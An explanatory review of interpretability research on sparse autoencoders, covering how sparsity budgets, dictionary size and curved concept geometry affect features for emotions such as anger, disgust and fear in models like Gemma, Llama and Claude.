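If the features for anger, fear and contempt each contain 0.23 of disgust, any two of them have a dot product of about 0.23² ≈ 0.05, even if the model's own directions for the three are at right angles. Mixing therefore raises the average dot product between features. In the model with 50 concepts, this average was lowest at the true budget of 11. It was still lowest near the true budget when the team put the 50 concepts into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap.

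The team then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many budgets. The measure rose sharply as the budget fell below about 200 active features. SAEs with about 200 active features were also the best at detecting labelled concepts using a few features each, on more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. This agreement is encouraging because the measure uses no labels.

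The measure is better at ruling out tight budgets than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it hardly changed over a wide range of budgets above the bend, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. It also matched the detection scores less well at high budgets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it alongside other tests where labelled data exist.

Low similarity between features can also mean that related concepts are missing. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a TopK SAE for the small model Pythia 70M in which nearly 14 per cent of the features were dead, compared with about 1 per cent under the paper's own method. The TopK feature directions were also mostly less similar to one another, with a 90th-percentile similarity of 0.327 against 0.516 for the new method. The paper interprets TopK's lower similarity as a sign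 that it had missed groups of related concepts. A dictionary with no features for irritation or resentment would score well on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure for the same reason. Comparing budgets within one design, as they did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Are public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right sparsity budget for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is between 200 and 250. Most of the SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia had budgets below 100. The Gemma Scope demonstration SAE has a budget of 71, and the Llama Scope SAEs have a budget of 50.

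If these budgets are too tight, many published features are blends of several concepts. Steering with one would push the model towards all of those concepts at once, even in combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. It could also push the model away from unrelated concepts, and the opposite of a concept's direction may not mean anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain the poor steering results in AxBench. It can't be the whole explanation, since Arad and colleagues later got much better steering from existing SAEs by choosing features differently.

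The figure of 200 needs testing before it is applied to other SAEs. It comes from a few layers of two small models and one dictionary size, and the best budget depends on dictionary size.

### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

An SAE can also mix concepts because its dictionary is too small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if an SAE has fewer features than there are true concepts, and the concepts are correlated, it merges parts of the correlated ones. This merging, which they call feature hedging, gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. They consider it almost certain that SAEs trained on language models have fewer features than there are true concepts, and that those concepts are correlated.

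The calculation for anger and disgust also applies when the dictionary has no disgust feature. On texts that express anger, alone or with disgust, the anger feature has the same error as before, p sin²t + q(1 − sin 2t), and tilts by the same angle. But raising the budget no longer helps, because the SAE has no second feature to fire.

Hedging differs from feature absorption, although both distort the anger feature. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active feature and tends to get worse in larger dictionaries, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller ones. A researcher who shrinks the dictionary to avoid absorption may therefore get more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because they contain small dictionaries by design, and the hedging paper proposes a modified version.

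A smaller dictionary needs a tighter budget. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the model with 50 concepts, the best budget fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even near that budget, where the features were clearest, they contained traces of the other 25 concepts, so choosing the right budget does not prevent this hedging.

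### Simple cues and scattered concepts

A tight budget can also favour a simple cue over the concept it accompanies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues this about the written reasoning of language models, in which words such as "wait" often recur. Such a word may have a single strong direction, while the reasoning varies along many directions at once.

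The same could happen with angry writing. Suppose swearing has strength 2 along one direction, and everything else that distinguishes angry text is spread over 100 directions at strength 0.2 each. The two parts have the same total squared strength, because 100 × 0.2² = 2². If all the directions are at right angles and the SAE has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when every value is reduced by λ/2 = 0.25 and any that would be negative is set to zero. The value for swearing falls to 1.75 and the other 100 fall to zero, so the best candidate for an anger feature would be a feature for swearing.

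This argument is idealised because it assumes the SAE's directions are fixed, whereas real training might find one direction that captures much of the scattered part. It still shows that the penalty treats two equally large signals very differently. The surviving value also shrinks in real SAEs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* measured shrinkage of up to about 25 per cent in Pythia 70M, using an L1 SAE with around 22 active features.

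### Two budgets for emotion features in Gemma 3

Shu and colleagues made a rare comparison by searching for emotion features in four Gemma 3 models with SAEs at two sparsity budgets. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists 10 to 20 active features for the tighter budget and 60 to 150 for the looser one. The table shows the results for anger. The effect is the average change in the score for the word "anger" when the team ablated one feature.

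| Gemma 3 model | Anger features, tight | Anger features, loose | Effect of one, tight | Effect of one, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, pre-trained | 25 | 62 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 30 | 47 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 12 billion, pre-trained | 29 | 71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 12 billion, instruction-tuned | 26 | 75 | 1.10 | 0.34 |

With the looser budget, the team found 1.6 to 2.9 times as many anger features, but each had a smaller effect. Multiplying the number of features by their average effect gives totals that differ by at most 40 per cent between the two budgets. These totals are only a rough guide, because the combined effect of several features may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Still, they suggest that a tighter budget produces a similar total effect with fewer features.

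The budget can also change conclusions about how a model represents an emotion. In the instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, the tight SAEs had 20 fear features with an average effect of 2.07, the fewest features and the largest effect of any emotion. The loose SAEs had 103 fear features with an average effect of 0.20, the smallest effect of any emotion. Based on the loose SAEs alone, fear would be one of this model's most scattered emotions, but in Shu and colleagues' averages over all the models it is the most concentrated. Their finding about disgust is more robust, since its features had the weakest average effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and budget.

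These numbers do not show which budget gives better anger features. Fewer, stronger features could mean that the tight SAEs describe anger more efficiently, or that each of their features blends several components that all favour the word "anger". The selection method may also explain part of the difference. It considers only features that fire on at least 1 per cent of the texts, and more features probably pass this test when the budget allows more to fire. Measuring how far the tight SAEs' features point towards disgust, fear or sadness would help to distinguish these explanations.

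### Broad features and the budget

Peng and colleagues suggest that tight budgets may also be the main cause of feature splitting, because their broad "a" feature no longer disappeared at middle dictionary sizes once 128 features could fire. The evidence is incomplete because they retrained only three of the seven dictionaries that had started with smaller budgets, leaving out the 2,048-feature dictionary in which the "a" feature had split.

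The retrained dictionaries also show how much of a dictionary depends on the sparsity budget. The table gives the share of directions in the Gemini dictionaries that had a match after retraining with a different budget. For comparison, it also gives the share that had a match after retraining with the same budget and a new random start.

| Dictionary size | Change of budget | Matched after the change | Matched after a new random start |
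|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 to 128 | 76% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 32 to 128 | 72% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 64 to 128 | 50% | 54% |

In the two smaller dictionaries, quadrupling the sparsity budget replaced noticeably more features than a new random start did. In the largest, doubling the budget made little difference beyond that of a new random start, perhaps because so many of the features were already unstable.

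Raising the budget had a drawback. In the dictionary of 512 features, the share of directions that also appeared in every larger dictionary fell from 59 to 43 per cent. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that small dictionaries need smaller budgets, and with Peng and colleagues' conclusion that it is reasonable to raise the budget along with dictionary size. However, some of the larger dictionaries still had a budget of 32, so part of the drop may come from the difference in budgets.

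Peng and colleagues assume in their theorems that the SAE has the correct budget. To test how much this matters, they generated data in which every input contained exactly eight atoms and trained SAEs with budgets from 1 to 32. Recovery still worked when the budget was somewhat wrong. Budgets far below eight especially harmed the features' firing patterns, which often did not reappear in larger dictionaries even when the directions did. An anger feature from a very sparse SAE might therefore have a sensible direction for steering but detect angry text poorly.

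### Finding the right budget for a real model

The artificial data had a correct budget because the researchers decided how many concepts each input would contain. A language model may not have a correct budget. If the strengths of its concepts decrease gradually, from a dominant topic to hundreds of faint associations, any cut-off between present and absent is partly arbitrary. The number of concepts present probably also varies between tokens, as Bussmann and colleagues' results with BatchTopK suggest.

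A single average budget may also be too tight for some features and too loose for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a budget of 750. Most features responded less to unrelated text than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but others responded strongly to a lot of text. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at such high budgets. The similarity measure was lowest at a budget of 250 to 300 for JumpReLU and about 200 for BatchTopK, so the best budget seems to depend on the design as well as the model.

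Automatic methods have not settled how large the budget should be. On artificial data, JumpReLU training ended near the correct budget for a wide range of penalties. A procedure that adjusted the budget during training to minimise the similarity measure also worked well on artificial data, but it needed a lot of tuning on real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention an SAE design that sets the number of active features separately for each input. That number tends to be far higher than researchers consider practical, which might be a fault in the design, or activations might contain that many concepts.

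The budget's effect on a particular anger feature is easier to check. Most Gemma Scope SAEs come in versions with different budgets for the same layer, so a researcher can find the feature's closest match in a version with a looser budget and subtract the match's direction from the feature's. If the difference points towards disgust, as measured by a contrast direction from labelled texts, the tighter budget has probably mixed the two emotions.

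## Is an emotion a single direction?

Testing an anger feature for traces of disgust assumes that a model has one direction for anger and another for disgust. Psychologists disagree about whether anger is a distinct emotion or a region in a continuous space of feelings. A single SAE feature can easily represent a distinct emotion but may represent a region badly.

### Basic emotions and the valence-arousal space

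The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that people have a few basic emotions, including anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Most SAE studies of emotion use this list. The main alternative describes each emotion by its valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal. In 1980 James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around a neutral centre. Many psychologists now prefer a V shape, with neutral states at the bottom and intense ones at the tops of the two arms, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states usually come with high arousal.

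If a model represented emotions only by valence and arousal, anger would be a mixture such as

anger = 0.8 × unpleasant + 0.6 × excited

An SAE could then describe anger with two features, neither of which was about anger. But fear is also unpleasant and excited, so the model would struggle to tell the two apart. A model could also combine the two pictures:

direction for an emotion = valence part + arousal part + a part of its own

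Under this combined picture, similar emotions have similar directions, but anger still has something that fear lacks.

### The geometry of the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues computed 171 emotion vectors from labelled stories and looked for the main directions along which the vectors differ. The first direction accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 per cent and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. The team could compare the emotions' positions along these directions with human ratings for 45 of the emotions. The first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66.

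The team did not find this surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model might show a similar structure when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, and they treated the result as a sanity check. The correlations are weak evidence about how Claude uses emotions, because any method that puts "furious" near "outraged" and far from "serene" would probably produce similar ones.

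The top two directions account for 41 per cent of the variance among the 171 vectors. They would account for nearly all of it if the vectors differed only in valence and arousal, and for about 0.6 per cent each if the vectors were unrelated and equally long, so the result fits the combined picture. The remaining 59 per cent is more informative about anger. Some of it may come from quirks of the stories, but not all, because steering with each vector promoted only its own emotion word. A vector made only of unpleasantness and excitement would have promoted "afraid" along with "angry".

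Open models show a similar pattern. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of emotions using a model's activations on Reddit comments. They treated a classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, so emotions that are hard to tell apart are close together. A two-dimensional map of these distances had the V shape, and it matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers.

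But the map leaves out a lot. For the 20 emotions Choi and Weber studied in Gemma, the variance was spread over the equivalent of about 17 dimensions, and 20 points can fill at most 19. Their distance measure probably contributes to this. Average accuracy in Gemma was above 90 per cent, so most distances were close to 1, and points that are all equally far apart need the maximum number of dimensions. They also found a modest curve in the arrangement, consistent with the bend of the V, but concluded that methods based on straight directions still work well. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes the emotional space as low-dimensional and likewise finds that directions encode emotions, across eight datasets in five languages.

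### Emotion spaces built from SAE features

None of these results came from an SAE. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built emotion spaces from SAE features of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They began with 26 emotion names and the words that people associate with each in large surveys. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose SAE activations were most similar to the name's, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy. The space for that emotion included every feature that fired on any of these words. They did this in English and Chinese, at three depths in each model. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 131,000 features for Gemma, and about 32,000 or 131,000 for Llama.

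This procedure selects many features. In one Gemma dictionary, the English space for fear had 986 features, and the 26 English spaces together contained 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384. Half of a general-purpose dictionary can't be about emotion, and a word such as "joyous" presumably also activates features for its spelling, grammar and the style of text it appears in. The team accepted some redundancy in exchange for wide coverage.

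They then compared the spaces with human ratings of valence and arousal. When they compressed the features to three dimensions, each dimension correlated with both ratings. But the compression method used the emotion labels. Emotions such as joy and horror differ in valence, so an arrangement that separates them is likely to correlate with valence anyway.

A second comparison avoids this problem. The team trained a model to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the SAE features each word activated. Features in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary, and significantly better than features in neither. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and predictions were less accurate when the team trained on one language and tested on the other. The pattern held across dictionary sizes.

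This shows that the shared features carry information about valence and arousal, but the comparison with the other features is less convincing. Features outside both spaces had not fired on any of the few hundred emotion words, so many of them may rarely fire on single words of any kind. A space built the same way from 26 unrelated topics, such as sports or foods, would have been a better control.

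For the steering test, the team chose the features that contributed most to each emotion, about 40 per emotion in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. They added the features' directions to the activations while the model wrote sentences built around 400 neutral words. They then measured the emotion with a separate classifier. Stronger steering produced more of the target emotion in both models and for all six basic emotions. When steered towards anger, Gemma answered a question about a moving painting with "This isn't art, it's an insult!"

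Adding many features at equal strength is the same as adding their sum, which is a single direction. The team used 45 features for fear, so the experiment shows that one direction can make a model write fearfully, even when no feature in the dictionary has that direction. It does not show that the model represents fear as 45 separate parts.

### Bodily disgust and moral disgust

An emotion might also have several directions because it has several subtypes. Shu and colleagues looked for subtypes of joy, sadness and disgust, which depended on many weak features in their experiments. They grouped texts about each emotion by which of its features were active, then read the texts in each group with the strongest activations.

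| Emotion | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust (Gemma 2 2B) | eating a spoiled pistachio, seeing someone eat live worms | a fellow soldier's cruelty, a man avoiding responsibility for his family's suffering |
| Joy (Gemma 2 2B) | visiting an aquarium with a boyfriend, singing with a band | getting into a first-choice university, receiving money for a planned purchase |

Shu and colleagues describe two kinds of disgust, physical and social, and two kinds of joy, one in experiences or company and the other in achievements or rewards. Larger models divided disgust more finely. Sadness did not separate cleanly, because most of its groups centred on loss. The team did not look for subtypes of anger.

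The evidence for these subtypes is suggestive at best, because they appeared only in some models and a clustering method returns groups whether or not the data have natural divisions. Some examples also seem to be in the wrong group. For instance, winning a race after weeks of training is grouped with the experiences, and seeing someone spit on the floor is grouped with the moral offences. Still, the division of disgust makes sense and could affect steering. A direction that averages the two subtypes might make a model write about rotten food when the user wanted moral outrage. The dictionaries had only about 16,000 or 32,000 features, and the team suggests that wider ones might show finer distinctions.

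### Weekdays on a circle

Subtypes can each have their own direction, but a continuous concept is harder to break into directions. In the best-known example, from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. They looked for such shapes by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining what each group contributed to the reconstructions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday, and interventions on the circle changed their answers.

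Engels and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a structure with several dimensions is a single unit. It is not a single unit if rotating and shifting it can divide it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle can't be divided in either way, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position.

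By this test, valence and arousal would be two ordinary directions if they varied independently. They do not vary independently in the V-shaped arrangement, where very unpleasant states are rarely calm, so they might form a single two-dimensional unit. Anger would then be a place within that unit. Engels and colleagues mainly use days, months and years as examples, and do not report a result for emotions.

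### How an SAE covers a curve

An SAE has no circular features, so it has to build a circle from straight directions. Four are enough: right, left, up and down. Two of them together can reconstruct any point exactly. But with more features, some point almost straight at each activation, which lowers an L1 penalty. With n evenly spaced features of length 1, a circle of radius 1, and an encoder that always chose the best values, the average sum of the activation values would be

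tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The L1 penalty is 1.27 with 4 features, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the extra features lower the penalty without adding any new concept.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call this tiling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They observed it when they trained small SAEs on a circle. On some higher-dimensional spheres, adding features was still reducing the loss at 10,000 features. They worried that a few common curved concepts could take up features that might otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because a single curved concept took up most of the remaining features.

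Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common concepts to the rarest, and how quickly the benefit of further tiling fades. Nobody has measured either rate well. Heavy tiling should leave many nearly identical directions in a dictionary, but Michaud and colleagues did not find large numbers of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined.

Milder tiling does seem to occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied continuous concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Most features covered only part of a concept's range. Some features for years fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. To reconstruct a concept, the SAEs needed far more features than the concept had dimensions.

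Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can cover the same curve with different features, and steering with one feature pushes an activation off the curve instead of along it. This could explain some of the unstable features that other researchers found, but it doesn't explain why anger was mixed with disgust in artificial data where every concept was a straight direction.

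### What tiling predicts for graded anger

Anger comes in degrees, from irritation to fury. A researcher could produce text covering this range by rewriting a complaint about a late parcel several times, making it a little angrier each time. What an SAE learns from such text should depend on how the model's activations change as the anger increases.

| Arrangement in the model | Features to expect | Response as the complaint gets angrier |
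|---|---|---|
| a straight line | one for anger | its value rises steadily |
| a curve | several, for overlapping ranges of intensity | each rises and then falls |
| separate states | one each for irritation, anger and fury | one gives way abruptly to another |

If a model represents degrees of anger along a curve, a feature labelled "anger" might respond only to moderate anger and miss a furious letter. A researcher could mistake this for absorption. Increasing the feature's activation also would not reliably change irritation into fury, because fury would have a different direction.

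Activation along the "afraid" vector rises with the Tylenol dose, which is some evidence that the model represents fear along a straight line. But activation along a fixed direction would also rise if the representation followed a gentle curve.

Michaud and colleagues have a more general reason to expect little tiling. When the points in their artificial data varied in strength as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. This is probably because a feature with a fixed threshold cannot pick out the same narrow range of angles at every strength. For example, a feature that fires when a point's dot product with the feature's direction exceeds 0.9 will fire within 26 degrees of that direction at strength 1, within 63 degrees at strength 2, and not at all at strength 0.5.

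This would apply to emotions if the angle represented the kind of emotion and the distance from neutral represented its intensity. Mild and fierce anger would then share features. But if the space had only two dimensions, about four features would be enough, perhaps for pleasant, unpleasant, calm and excited, with none for anger. Real dictionaries have features that make a model repeat "anger", another sign that models represent more than valence and arousal.

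The weekday circle is less continuous than it first appeared. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentioning an early or late time of day moved a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size, and moving an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

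When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle of days at a steady speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes when they steered between days. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes when they steered in layers close to the output.

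A neat V or circle of emotions is therefore weak evidence that points between them represent anything in the model. Emotions could still be more continuous than weekdays, because they vary in intensity. Choi and Weber found that when a model mistook one emotion for another, the activation tended to fall between the two, so real text does produce activations between emotions. But they averaged the activations over each comment, so a comment that was half angry and half sad would also fall in between.

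Nobody seems to have tested directly whether SAE features divide anger into ranges. The late-parcel experiment would be a simple test using public SAEs. Repeating it with several dictionary sizes would help distinguish a curve from a straight line, since a larger dictionary should divide a curve into more, narrower ranges but should not need extra features for a straight line.

### Do varied human emotions rule out a direction for anger?

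*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) raises an objection based on research on human emotion. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific brain regions for emotions such as anger and fear. Later work found that brain activity for the same emotion varies between people and between occasions. If human fear has no uniform pattern of brain activity, a consistent fear vector in Claude is poor evidence that Claude has something like fear. Goldenberg and Gross think the vector looks more like a learned representation of what fear means.

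They also argue that an emotion temporarily reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, and that the study of Claude shows nothing comparable. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so their results do not establish whether the vectors change what later layers attend to.

The objection is a good reason not to equate an emotion vector with an emotion, but it is not an argument against concept directions. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, and a concept can be stable even when its instances vary. For example, people recognise anger in both a shouting match and a cold silence, although the two probably involve different states of the body and brain.

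Their point about variability does suggest a further check on concept directions. Averaging the activations from 1,200 stories about anger produces one vector, however much the stories differ. If half of them had the activation (1, 0), for outrage, and half had (0, 1), for irritation, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of them. Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors worked on new texts, so the stories for each emotion must have something in common. Researchers could find out how much by measuring how far individual stories lie from the average and checking whether stories about anger form separate groups, as some texts about disgust did.
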